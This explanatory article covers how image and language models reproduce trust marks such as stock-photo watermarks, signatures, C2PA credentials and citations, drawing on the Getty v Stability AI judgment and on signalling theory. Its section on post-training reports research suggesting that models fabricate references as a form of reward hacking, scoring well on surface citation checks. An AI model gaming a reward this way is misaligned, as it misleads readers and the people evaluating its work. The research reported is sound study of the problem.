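# How generative models imitate watermarks, signatures, citations and credentials

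## What a trust signal is and what makes one reliable

A trust signal is any mark that people or machines take as evidence that something is authentic or that its source is competent. Examples include a photo agency's logo across a picture, a scholar's reference, a registrar's seal on a diploma and a doctor's licence number. Few readers check the facts behind such marks, and the marks exist mainly to save them from having to. Generative models, the AI systems that learn patterns from existing text, images, audio or video and produce similar material, now reproduce many of these marks.

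Misleading trust signals differ in how hard they are to detect. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, produced pictures bearing the logo of the photo agency Getty Images, which sued the company in England's High Court (*Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, 2025). Some of the logos were garbled and easy to spot at a glance. In New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that the chatbot ChatGPT had made up, which looked right until someone searched for them. In June 2023 a federal judge ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how, in September 2025, Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signature passed the check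 meant to catch fakes, so the picture validated as a photograph.

### The marks

| Mark | What it consists of | What people take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | A logo or text laid over an image | Who owns or made the image |
| Invisible watermark | A hidden statistical pattern in text, images, audio or video | Which company's model produced the item |
| Reference | An author, title and date, or a case name and number, in a fixed form | That a source exists and supports the statement |
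| Professional credential | A title, a licence number, or a claim to have checked something | That the speaker is competent |
| Seal, stamp or handwritten signature | An official design, or a name in ink, or a picture of either | That an office or a person approved the document |
| Digital signature | A number computed from a file with a secret key, which anyone can check with the matching public key | That the key's holder signed this exact file |
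| Certificate | A signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person, company or device | Whose key it is |
| Content Credentials (C2PA) | A signed record of a file's origin and edits, in an industry-standard format | How the file came about |

Google DeepMind's SynthID is a prominent family of invisible watermarks that other companies have since adopted. An invisible watermark is useless without its detector, the program that tests content for the watermark's pattern. The detector's false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it wrongly reports as marked.

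### Why faking has to cost something

The theory of signals began in economics, with hiring. An employer cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, so the employer judges by what is visible, such as schooling, and applicants know this. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed that schooling can still be informative, but only if it is harder for less productive people to obtain. If it is equally hard for everyone, applicants facing the same wage offers all choose the same amount of schooling, and the employer cannot use it to tell them apart.

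In Spence's example, members of one group are worth 1 to an employer and members of another are worth 2. Reaching education level y takes money and effort worth y for the less productive group, but only y/2 for the more productive group. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached some level y\*, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive person ends up with 2 − y\* by studying and 1 by not studying, so does not study if y\* is above 1. A more productive person ends up with 2 − y\*/2 by studying, so studies if y\* is below 2. If y\* is 1.5, studying yields 0.5 for the less productive and 1.25 for the more productive, compared with 1 for not studying. Only the more productive study, so employers are right to treat education as a sign of productivity, even though education in this model makes nobody more productive.

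If a device lets the less productive group study at the other group's cost, y/2, they too end up with 1.25 at a bar of 1.5, so they clear it. Moving the bar does not help, because any level low enough to attract the more productive group now attracts everyone. Diplomas still exist, but the people who hold them are on average no more productive than the population as a whole.

Judith Donath of the MIT Media Lab applied this reasoning, and parallel work on animal displays, to online communication. Donath (1998), in *Identity and deception in the virtual community*, distinguished assessment signals, which a sender cannot produce without having the quality in question, from conventional signals, which mean something only by custom. Lifting a 500-pound weight is an assessment signal of strength, whereas wearing a T-shirt that says "Powerlifter" is a conventional one, which stops indicating strength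 if enough weak people wear the shirt. Donath (2007), in *Signals in Social Supernets*, wrote that, in general, a signal is reliable when the burden of producing it deceptively outweighs the benefit.

Conventional signals can be reliable if cheats are punished. Anybody can buy a siren and speed through traffic, but the law penalizes people who do. Someone has to catch the cheat first, however, and the effort this takes is what biologists call the cost of probing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which involved fake citations generated by ChatGPT, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York listed the time and money the opposing party spends exposing the deception among the harms.

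People often summarise this as the rule that a mark is informative only while faking it costs more than earning it. The rule is useful, but it doesn't mean that honest marks must be expensive. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) used a general model of animal signalling to show that an honest sender's own cost can take any value, even a negative one, without undermining honest communication. The trade-off that a sender would face by exaggerating keeps signals honest. For example, a registrar can stamp a diploma for almost nothing without making the stamp less reliable.

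Most of the marks in the table are conventional. A logo is a patch of pixels, and a licence number is a few digits. The skill and time needed to make a passable fake protected these marks, as did the fear of being caught. Generative models remove most of the need for that skill and time.

Tailored job applications became a less reliable signal on Freelancer.com after the spread of large language models, the text generators behind chatbots. Workers on the site bid for short jobs and send a written proposal with each bid. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied its coding jobs before and after the models spread. Before, one standard deviation more tailoring improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted who would finish the job. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring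 fell sharply, and it no longer predicted completion. Among proposals from the site's own AI writing tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids on the same site around the launch of that tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a callback fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, as one would expect if employers could not tell the two apart. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. This shift may favour established workers over newcomers.

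The extent of the resulting harm is less clear. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the five months after the launch. The two results are compatible, since totals can stay the same while the jobs go to different people. But the larger effect comes from a simulation and has not yet been observed in actual hires.

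### Measuring what a mark is worth

A single fraction, the likelihood ratio, captures how far a mark should move a reader:

P(mark | genuine) / P(mark | fake)

The likelihood ratio for a mark is the share of genuine items that carry it divided by the share of fakes that do. Multiplying the odds that an item is genuine by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the mark. Spence similarly described employers as revising their probabilities with each new hire.

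Suppose that 100 of 1,000 documents are fake, and that 95% of the genuine documents and 2% of the fakes carry a seal. Then 855 genuine documents and 2 fakes have the seal, so 99.8% of sealed documents are genuine. The seal is 47.5 times as common among genuine documents as among fakes, so seeing it raises the odds that a document is genuine from 9:1 to 427.5:1. If 90% of the fakes carry the seal instead, that ratio drops to 1.06, and 855 of the 945 sealed documents are genuine. That is 90.5%, barely more than the 90% of all documents that are genuine.

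The genuine documents and their seals are the same in both cases. Only the bottom of the fraction changes, because that is the part easy imitation affects, and readers rarely see it. A clerk who learned the job in the first case expects 2 fakes among the sealed documents, and in the second case lets 90 through. A missing seal also becomes weaker evidence of forgery. In the first case, 98 of the 143 unsealed documents are fake (69%), compared with 10 of 55 (18%) in the second.

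An invisible watermark is usually taken as evidence that a particular company's model produced an item. The strength of that evidence is the share of the model's items that the detector flags, divided by the share of items from other sources that it flags. If nobody forges the mark, the second share is the detector's false positive rate. If the detector catches nearly all marked items and wrongly flags one unmarked item in a million, the ratio is close to a million. If one in every thousand items from other sources carries a forged mark, the ratio falls to about a thousand, however good the detector is.

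### Digital signatures, from the beginning

A digital signature is strong because it is different for every file, whereas a signature in ink looks much the same on every page. The signer first applies a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a short number called a digest. Changing even one comma produces a very different digest, and for the hash functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. The signer then combines the digest with a secret key to compute the signature. The recipient recomputes the digest from the file and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches it. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, anyone can run this check, but only the holder of the secret key can sign.

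Toy numbers make RSA, one of the algorithms in the standard, easy to follow. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, and the secret key 7. Say the file's digest is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature. The recipient raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the digest. If somebody has altered the file and its digest is now 5, the test fails. The 7 comes from the factors of 33, which are 3 and 11: it is the number that, multiplied by the public 3, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone can factor 33. A modern key uses a number of more than 600 digits, and its security rests on how hard that number is to factor. (Real schemes also pad the digest before signing it.)

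The training data of a language model contain many signature blocks, so the model can print a convincing one, with the header line and rows of random-looking characters at the right length. But those examples do not supply the one number that is valid for the file at hand. A blind guess succeeds one time in 33 with the toy key, and about one time in 2^2048 with a 2,048-bit key. A model may also reproduce a genuine signature exactly from its training data, but that signature will verify only on the file it came from, whereas a copied Getty logo looks equally plausible on any picture. These limits protect only readers who run the verification test, because a fake block can look genuine.

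A model that can run code can, however, create a new pair of keys and sign any file with them. The signature will verify, but it shows only that the holder of that key signed the file, not who the holder is. To establish identity, a certificate authority confirms who an applicant is and signs a certificate, which ties the public key to that name. A higher authority may vouch for the first one, and the chain ends with an authority on a list that the checking software accepts by default. Web browsers check sites the same way.

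Content Credentials, a standard from an industry body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), combine all these parts. Under C2PA's specification, a camera records statements about a photograph, called assertions, including hashes that tie the record to the image. It lists the assertions in a claim, signs the claim, and embeds the whole bundle, called a manifest, in the picture file. Any later change to the image invalidates the record. According to C2PA (2025), a successful check means that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that the signer is on a trusted list, but not that the record is true. The flying pug image had a valid signature even though the scene had never been in front of the lens.

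A digital signature is reliable only if forging it without the key takes too much computation to be practical. Imitating signatures does not reduce that computation, but new mathematics can. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports a technique that is practical against 1,024-bit keys, which are already obsolete, and that lowers the estimated security of larger keys in some uses. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the computation needed to forge signatures under 1,024-bit RSA, while 2,048-bit keys remain secure. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) recounts how an Anthropic model found a flaw in HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The work of recovering a secret key for the smallest test version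 fell from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, and the designers withdrew the scheme. On 2 December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography now in use, but did not name an algorithm. Three days later, according to *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026), no public evidence supported rumours that 2,048-bit RSA had been broken.

### Three routes to a false mark

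Some false marks come from the training data. Expert witnesses in the Getty case agreed that the logos were caused by memorisation, a model's reproduction of specific material from its training data, according to a law firm's summary, Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability*. Invisible watermarks can also appear in a model's output because its developer trained it on marked content. These are called inherited watermarks, and researchers call the property radioactivity. Signalling theory fits these cases badly because it assumes a sender who weighs costs against gains, and here there may be no such person. A stray agency logo, for example, makes a picture less useful to whoever wanted it. Penalties for deceivers do little about these marks, so the people who choose the data and train the model have to prevent them.

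Other false marks appear because a user asks for them or because the format calls for them. A user may ask for a receipt with a shop's stamp on it, and the model draws one. Another user may want nothing false, but legal briefs contain citations, so the model writes text in the form of citations. A fabricated reference is a correctly formatted citation to a work or court case that does not exist. It often leads to false attribution, the wrong conclusion that a named person, company or model produced something. In New York, the lawyers had to write to every judge named on an invented opinion, the ABA Journal reported. Inspecting such a mark more closely does little good, since its form is correct. Someone has to pay for a check against a source outside the document, such as a court's records or a licensing register.

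An attacker can also target the checking system itself. In watermark forgery, or spoofing, the attacker makes content test as marked even though the watermark's owner never produced it. With signatures, the attacker gets a genuine key to sign false content, as happened with the Nikon camera. These marks pass the check that would expose an invented citation or a printed signature block, so readers can do little about them, and whoever runs the system has to fix it. Nikon paused its signing service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. That meant withdrawing them from honest photographers too. Such forgeries may be rare, but their rarity makes each one more persuasive. In the first case of the seals example, readers have good reason to be 99.8%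 sure of the 2 fakes that get through.

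## Visible watermarks and artists' signatures in generated images

### How a logo gets into a picture

The Getty logos that appeared in Stable Diffusion's pictures are a by-product of training. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture remains. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), expert witnesses Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley (for Getty) and Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg (for Stability) agreed on an account of how such a model learns. The judge, Joanna Smith, drew on that account in the High Court's judgment.

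During training, a program compresses a picture from the web and adds a random amount of noise to it. The network receives the noisy version together with the picture's caption and has to predict the noise. The program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the prediction would have been slightly better. If z is the compressed picture, ε the noise, t the noise level and c the caption, the noisy version is

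zₜ = aₜz + bₜε

where aₜ and bₜ set the mix at each level. Training reduces the average of

‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

which is the squared gap between the true noise and the network's prediction, ε̂. Predicting the noise amounts to restoring the picture, since subtracting the one leaves the other.

A single picture changes the weights only a little, because the other pictures processed alongside it shift them in other directions. Features shared by many pictures change the weights most. The photographs on Getty's website all carry the agency's name in a grey translucent banner, in much the same place, and Getty supplies clean copies only under licence. A network that restores the banner whenever the caption resembles a Getty caption therefore makes smaller errors on a great many pictures. Stability admitted that one of the collections behind its models listed about 12.3 million Getty items, though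 the judge declined to find how many were used in training.

A trained model samples from the range of pictures that fit a caption, so it puts the logo on only some of them. Suppose that 30% of the training pictures captioned "news photo" have the banner. Early in generation, the noise in the corner may happen to be five times as likely with a banner there as without one. The odds of a banner then rise from 30:70 to 150:70, a probability of 68%. The model removes noise on that basis, which makes the banner clearer and raises the odds again at the next step. If the noise is instead five times as likely without a banner, the probability falls to 8% and the corner usually ends up clean. Over many starting patterns, an ideal model would draw the banner in about 30% of its "news photo" pictures.

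The wording of a prompt affects how likely a watermark is to appear, and users noticed this quickly. In September 2022, Stability's chief executive was told that prompts containing "vector art" very frequently produced repeated logos of iStock, Getty's sister site, which sells many such illustrations. Another user wrote to Getty about a prompt that produced iStock logos in well over half of the results. When a Reddit user retried a "vector art" prompt with "trending on ArtStation" (a portfolio site for artists) added, only one picture had the logo.

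### Copying a picture and learning a logo

A model can also reproduce a whole training picture, which the experts distinguished from drawing a logo. A network trained on the same material too often may overfit, making small errors on its training data and large ones on anything new, because some of its weights have come to represent individual pictures. This happens mainly because the same picture appears many times in the collection or because training passes over the collection too many times. Unusual pictures that share few patterns with the rest are especially likely to be memorised. In a study by Carlini and colleagues that the experts cited, models memorised pictures that appeared between 200 and 3,000 times in the training data.

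A model also needs repetition to learn a logo, but the pictures and captions around the logo must vary. If the only watermarked picture in the collection were one photograph repeated a thousand times, the model would memorise the photograph and logo together instead of learning the logo separately. Because of this difference, typing a memorised picture's caption usually reproduces the picture, whereas a logo has appeared with too many captions to be tied to any one of them.

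An image model too small to store all its training pictures can plausibly still learn a logo that many of them share. The weights of the first Stable Diffusion versions fill 3.44 gigabytes. Stability's training sets came from LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion captioned picture links, which takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded. That leaves little more than half a byte of weights per picture, far too little to store them all, but the model has to represent a logo shared by millions of pictures only once.

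A Getty logo on a generated picture is good evidence that the model was trained on Getty images, but poor evidence of where the picture came from. In December 2022, a user asked Stable Diffusion v2.1 for a Japanese temple garden with cherry blossom, and about half the results had something resembling Getty's grey stamp. Attributing those pictures to Getty would be wrong, but the user who posted them correctly concluded that Getty images were in the training data.

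### How Getty tested the models

The High Court heard detailed evidence on how often this happens, and almost none of it yielded a rate. Farid and Emma Varty, a solicitor at Getty's law firm, tried four sorts of prompt on successive versions of Stable Diffusion:

- captions copied word for word from Getty's websites, such as a long description of Barack Obama and François Hollande at the White House
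- the same captions after ChatGPT had reworded them
- new prompts in the style of Getty's captions, with names, venues and dates
- short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art"

All four produced logos on the earlier versions. But Varty agreed in cross-examination that her only aim was to produce watermarks, and that she would have kept a prompt that gave absurd or ugly pictures as long as they had logos. Brox called the exercise an "adversarial attack", though he did not mean this as a criticism. He considered the tests valid as a "proof of existence", but thought they could not show how likely an ordinary user was to see a logo. Farid accepted that Getty's own captions made logos more likely because the model had trained on Getty's pictures.

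Getty replied that real users might well paste in its captions to get a similar picture without paying. Prompts from its own image generator gave this some support, since 690 of 470,000, or about 15 in 10,000, matched a Getty caption for five words or more. A sample of 10,000 prompts from Stable Diffusion's users contained one match, "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone might write. The judge therefore disregarded the copied captions, along with the reworded and imitated ones. She accepted "vector art" and "news photo" because real users had typed both.

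Stability's tests had the opposite weakness. Its lawyers randomly chose 1,000 prompts from a public collection of real ones and made 4,000 requests to each of four versions, v1.4, v2.1, SD XL and v1.6. No logos appeared. Yet users of v2.1 had posted pictures with Getty logos, and Stability conceded that logos from the v1 models were not trivially rare. A sample of this size can miss uncommon events. If one picture in 1,333 had a logo, 4,000 independent pictures would still show none about 5% of the time. By one estimate in evidence, people made 2 million pictures a day through Stability's official channels. If one in 1,333 of those had a logo, that would be about 1,500 a day. The experts agreed that Getty's prompts probably overstated the general frequency of logos and that Stability's probably understated it.

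Stability held better data: more than 243 million pictures that users had made on DreamStudio, its image-generation website. Its lawyers said that transferring them would take 472 hours and that storing them would be very expensive, and Getty did not press for them. The court therefore ruled on whether at least one person in the UK had probably encountered a logo from each version. The law required no more than that, because Stability had not argued that the number was too small to matter.

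### What filtering achieved

The obvious remedy is to remove watermarked pictures before training. Developers do this with a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that a picture has a watermark, and discard everything above some threshold. The results in the Getty case improved from version to version:

| Version and release | Filtering of the training data | Logos in Getty's tests | Probable real use in the UK | Trade mark result |
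|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.2 to v1.4, August 2022 | Discarded pictures rated more than 50% likely to have a watermark | Getty and iStock | Getty and iStock | iStock marks infringed |
| v2.0 and v2.1, November and December 2022 | Filtered again, for a model trained from scratch | Getty only | Getty only | Getty marks infringed, on a v2.1 picture |
| SD XL 1.0, July 2023 | Further removal during development | One Getty logo, from a copied caption | None shown | Claim dismissed |
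| v1.6, November 2023 | Effective filtering, as the judge inferred | Three Getty logos, one after a prompt that named Getty | None shown | Claim dismissed |

The network had probably learned the logos before the first filter removed them from its data, because v1.2 resumed training from v1.1, which showed no sign of watermark filtering. Version 2.0 was trained from scratch. No one showed it producing iStock logos, but it still produced Getty's.

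A filter can catch nearly every watermark and still leave many marked pictures for a model to learn from. If it caught 99.9% of 12.3 million marked pictures, 12,300 would remain. That is more than the 3,000 copies at the top of the range in which Carlini and colleagues found whole pictures memorised. The comparison is rough, since the experts could not say whether logos need the same number of exposures, and some Getty items in the collection may not have had a visible logo. The share of marked pictures among those with similar captions probably matters more than the total. Still, the calculation shows why the experts could agree that even the best filter leaves some marks behind.

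Stability employees discussed watermarks in internal messages while working on SD XL. In February 2023 one wrote that visible watermarks were "in half of the data", and the judge inferred that this referred to the set then being used to train the next version. In early March colleagues described the logos as an obstacle to launch. They were removing marked pictures, and one thought the remaining Getty logos came from copies people had posted on Pinterest, which a filter based on Getty's web addresses would miss. On 10 March one employee reported a watermark in every other picture from one test version and none so far from its successor. Testers also began to see random furniture in their pictures, apparently as a side effect of the change, and one of them connected it with what he called the "watermark killer".

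Getty made 2,600 attempts to generate logos with the released SD XL and v1.6, using prompts designed to produce them, and got none. The four logos in the table came from separate tests that Getty ran for a copyright claim it later dropped. Its staff and lawyers also searched Reddit, Discord and Twitter and found no examples from either model. This is reasonably strong evidence of a large improvement, because users had complained on Reddit about earlier versions. It does not prove that the models could never produce a logo, but the judge did not need such proof because the burden of proof lay with Getty.

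Users can do less, though many image generators accept a negative prompt, a list of things to leave out. One Reddit user said that adding "watermark" or "text" to the negative prompt usually removed the logo. But the person who asked for the temple garden still got a faint stamp, and another user saw many watermarks despite listing the word.

### The trade mark findings

English law treats a mark identical to a registered trade mark more strictly than a merely similar one. If the goods or services are also identical, the owner need not prove that anyone is likely to be confused. The iStock logos from v1.2 met this test. The clearest Getty logo from a real user did not, because it seemed to read "imaiges", with an extra letter. The judge set aside a cleaner one, on a picture of Obama, because it was generated from one of the copied captions.

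The temple garden logo still infringed under the rule for similar marks, which does require a likelihood of confusion. The judge held that less technical users might think Getty had supplied the picture. More technical users would realise it had not, but a significant proportion of them might think Stability had trained the model under a licence from Getty. One user had written to Getty in October 2022 to ask whether pictures with iStock logos were legal to use and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty. Getty's claim that the logos damaged or exploited its reputation failed.

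In Getty Images v Stability AI, the judge described her findings as "historic and extremely limited in scope". They rest on a handful of pictures and cannot simply be extended to the same models' other outputs, because each generated logo is different. Getty conceded that one badly blurred example could not count as identical to its mark. A garbled logo gives viewers a warning that an accurate copy would not, and the legal result depends on how many of them would notice it.

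### Why the developer was responsible

Stability argued that the user makes the picture by writing the prompt and running the model, so the company that offers the model is not responsible for a logo in the picture. Its terms of service said users were solely responsible for what they generated. It also relied on European cases in which Google, eBay and Amazon escaped liability for trade marks that advertisers or sellers had used on their services.

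The High Court rejected the comparison. In the earlier cases an independent business had chosen to use the trade mark, whereas nobody using Stable Diffusion wanted a watermark, and Stability itself argued that a watermark spoils a picture for most purposes. A user does not control something that appears unasked. Stability had offered the models to the public and, from v2.0 onwards, had chosen the training data and the filters. Farid gave the example of a model that has never trained on dogs, which won't produce pictures of them however often a user asks. More detailed prompts give the user more control, but never the complete control of someone painting in Photoshop.

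The reasoning is persuasive for unwanted logos, but would be less so if a user deliberately asked for a Getty watermark. Getty had agreed not to rely on prompts that contained its trade marks. The judge also found Stability directly liable only for the versions it offered through its own services. Stability was not directly liable for downloads of the v1 models from the pages of CompVis, an academic group in Munich that had published them after Stability paid for the computing. So a company that funds and publicises a model may escape liability for copies that its partners release, even if those copies produce the same logos.

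### The appeals and the American case

In December 2025, the same High Court judge refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She saw no real prospect of Stability overturning her findings of fact. IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* pointed out that Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly.

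Getty did get permission to appeal on copyright. It had argued that the model was an "infringing copy" because making the weights involved copying its photographs, even though the weights do not contain them. The judge had dismissed that claim, reasoning that a model which never stored the photographs is not a copy of them. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal concerns whether the model itself is an infringing copy, so it will not settle who is liable for a logo in the output.

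The logos have a different role in Getty's US lawsuit, which it filed in Delaware in 2023 and refiled in California in 2025. Section 1202(a) of the US copyright statute forbids knowingly supplying false copyright management information with the intent to induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement. This information includes details that accompany a work, such as its title, author or owner. Getty claims that its logo, even distorted, is false information of this kind when it appears on a picture that Getty neither made nor owns.

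Getty's claim under section 1202(a) describes the falsehood well, because the logo names the wrong owner. Intent is harder to prove. Stability's internal messages show that employees knew about the logos, which helps Getty, but they also show employees trying to get rid of them. The English judge saw no basis for saying that Stability had meant to gain an unfair advantage from the logos. Her trade mark findings did not depend on intent, whereas section 1202(a) does, so the same evidence could be enough in London but not in California. The American case was still undecided when the English judgment came out, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

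### Logos in video and signatures on paintings

The problem was worse in early video generators. In March 2023, a text-to-video model on ModelScope, a model-sharing site run by Alibaba, became known for producing clips with the logo of the stock agency Shutterstock across them. Its training data included WebVid, a collection of about 10 million watermarked previews of stock clips. When nearly every training clip has the same logo, a model is likely to reproduce it whatever the prompt, and avoiding phrases associated with stock footage does not help much. Filtering out watermarked clips would have removed most of the collection. AnimateDiff, a system that lets existing text-to-image models generate short video clips, used WebVid in a different way. A small add-on was first trained to absorb the look of the clips, including the watermarks, and then a separate part was trained to learn movement.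 The add-on is left out when the system generates video.

Models reproduce painters' signatures differently from watermarks. In late 2022, users of Lensa, a portrait app built on Stable Diffusion, noticed scrawls resembling the remains of artists' signatures in the corners of their pictures. The model may have copied these from particular paintings, as many people assumed, but a scrawl alone doesn't show that. Paintings tend to have a signature near the bottom edge, and the name varies by painter, so training on them teaches a model to put marks in the corner but not which letters to draw.

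Getty's watermark has the agency's name on every picture, with the photographer's name, which varies, below it. In the generated pictures before the court, the agency's name was often readable, but the photographer's was consistently a smudge. An illegible scrawl on a generated painting is likewise consistent with a model having learned from many different signatures. A readable signature would be much stronger evidence that the model had learned from many works by one artist, or had memorised one of them.

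A pseudo-signature is illegible, so it rarely leads viewers to credit the image falsely to a named artist. It may still suggest that a person painted the picture. Signatures that users request for contracts or certificates raise different problems, which are better discussed with generated documents.

### Whether newer models still do it

The evidence from the Getty case covers only models released up to 2023, so it cannot show directly what the image models of 2025 and 2026 do. The High Court noted that Stability had retired every version at issue by December 2025. Watermarks became less common between v1.4 and SD XL, which gives good reason to expect few stock logos from a developer that filters its data carefully, but little reason to expect any improvement without such filtering. Making a model larger or improving its picture quality does not remove the need to filter. The SD XL test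 version that produced a watermark in every other picture was more advanced than v1.4.

Measuring how often a model draws logos would require a very large sample of ordinary prompts, or a count of logos in the pictures that a company already stores for its users. Scattered screenshots can prove that a model still draws logos, but a lack of them proves less, because most people delete a spoiled picture without reporting it. Newer models are also much better at spelling, so any logo that still appears is more likely to be legible and less likely to contain an error, such as an extra letter, that would warn viewers.

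## References to papers and court cases that do not exist

Much like an image model that scrawls a signature on a painting, a language model that fabricates a reference has learned the form but not the content. But a language model can spell, so its invented reference is readable, and readers have to look it up to discover that it doesn't exist.

### Why the form is easy and the facts are hard

References follow a template. A reference to a paper lists, in order, the authors' names, year, title, journal, volume and page numbers, and often a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to the work online. A citation to an American court decision is shorter and gives the two parties, a volume number, the abbreviated name of a series of law reports, a page and a year. Every reference in the training data helps a model learn the template, but it can learn a paper's page numbers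 only from references to that paper.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on how probable each token is given the text so far. After a journal's name and volume, digits are by far the most probable continuation, so the model writes some even if its training data contained little evidence about which digits are right.

Models therefore cite famous works most reliably. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and obtained 331,809 usable ones. Well-known papers, such as the one that introduced the image-analysis network U-Net, recurred across runs more consistently than invented ones. The share of invalid references rose with the stated year of publication, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025, probably because training data contain few mentions of the newest papers. In *How LLMs Cite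 and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) also found that all ten models tested fabricated more when asked for recent references than for seminal ones.

### Why errors on rare facts are statistically expected

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave a mathematical account of why these occur even if the training text contains no errors. They began with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid when half are of each kind. Any language model can do this crudely if one accepts every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. They proved that

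err ≥ 2 · err꜀ − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own statements that are false and err꜀ is the share it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors. The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability that the model gives to the accepted statements as a group and their actual share of the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small. For each real combination of author, title and page number there are a great many plausible false ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny too. If a model cannot tell real references from invented ones at all, it sorts half of them wrongly, and its own error rate must be close to 100%.

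A second theorem estimates how often a model is in that position. For arbitrary facts, the error rate is at least roughly the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements about who wrote which paper, and 300 of them concern papers that appear only once. According to an estimate by Alan Turing, the share of observations that occur only once approximates the chance that the next observation is new. About 30% of questions would then concern papers the model has never seen, and nearly all its guesses about them would be wrong because there are so many possible answers.

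The theorem applies to a base model, which has had only its initial training on text and gives answers about as often as that text does. A model could avoid the errors by outputting "I don't know", but reference lists hardly ever contain such a statement. The theorem also assumes that facts follow no pattern, while references follow some, since researchers tend to publish repeatedly on the same subject. It explains why obscure papers lead to errors, but it doesn't predict a particular rate of fabricated references.

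### Why later training has not removed them

Developers make a base model useful through further training, called post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models discourage them from answering "I don't know" at this stage. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for declining.

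Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the question. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and the 10% guess scores −8 on average.

It is harder to establish whether training rewards fake references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of openly available models on 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. Post-training raised fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models. A program that scored answers only on the surface features of their citations scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time,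 because they contained more citations. These results fit the incentive theory. But fabrication did not rise most on the questions where Naboulsi had predicted it would, and the models simply following the request for citations could explain the other results.

Whether a model invents references depends partly on what the user asks for. In Naser's test, none of the 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for references contained a formal one. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) found that stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references. A user who demands twenty sources on a narrow subject may be asking for more than the model knows.

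### One fabricated reference, field by field

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found the reference below in a paper at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language technology.

| Field | What the reference gives | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black | Names of real researchers in the field |
| Title | "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback" | No such paper |
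| Journal | *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* | A real journal that publishes such work |
| Year and volume | 2022, volume 10 | The two agree |
| Pages | 1–15 | A plausible length, but no such article |
| Link | A working web link | Leads to Canine, a 2022 paper by other authors on a different subject |

Most of these details would pass a check individually, but together they describe a paper that does not exist. A reader discovers this only by searching for the title or following the link. The reference also credits three people with work they did not do.

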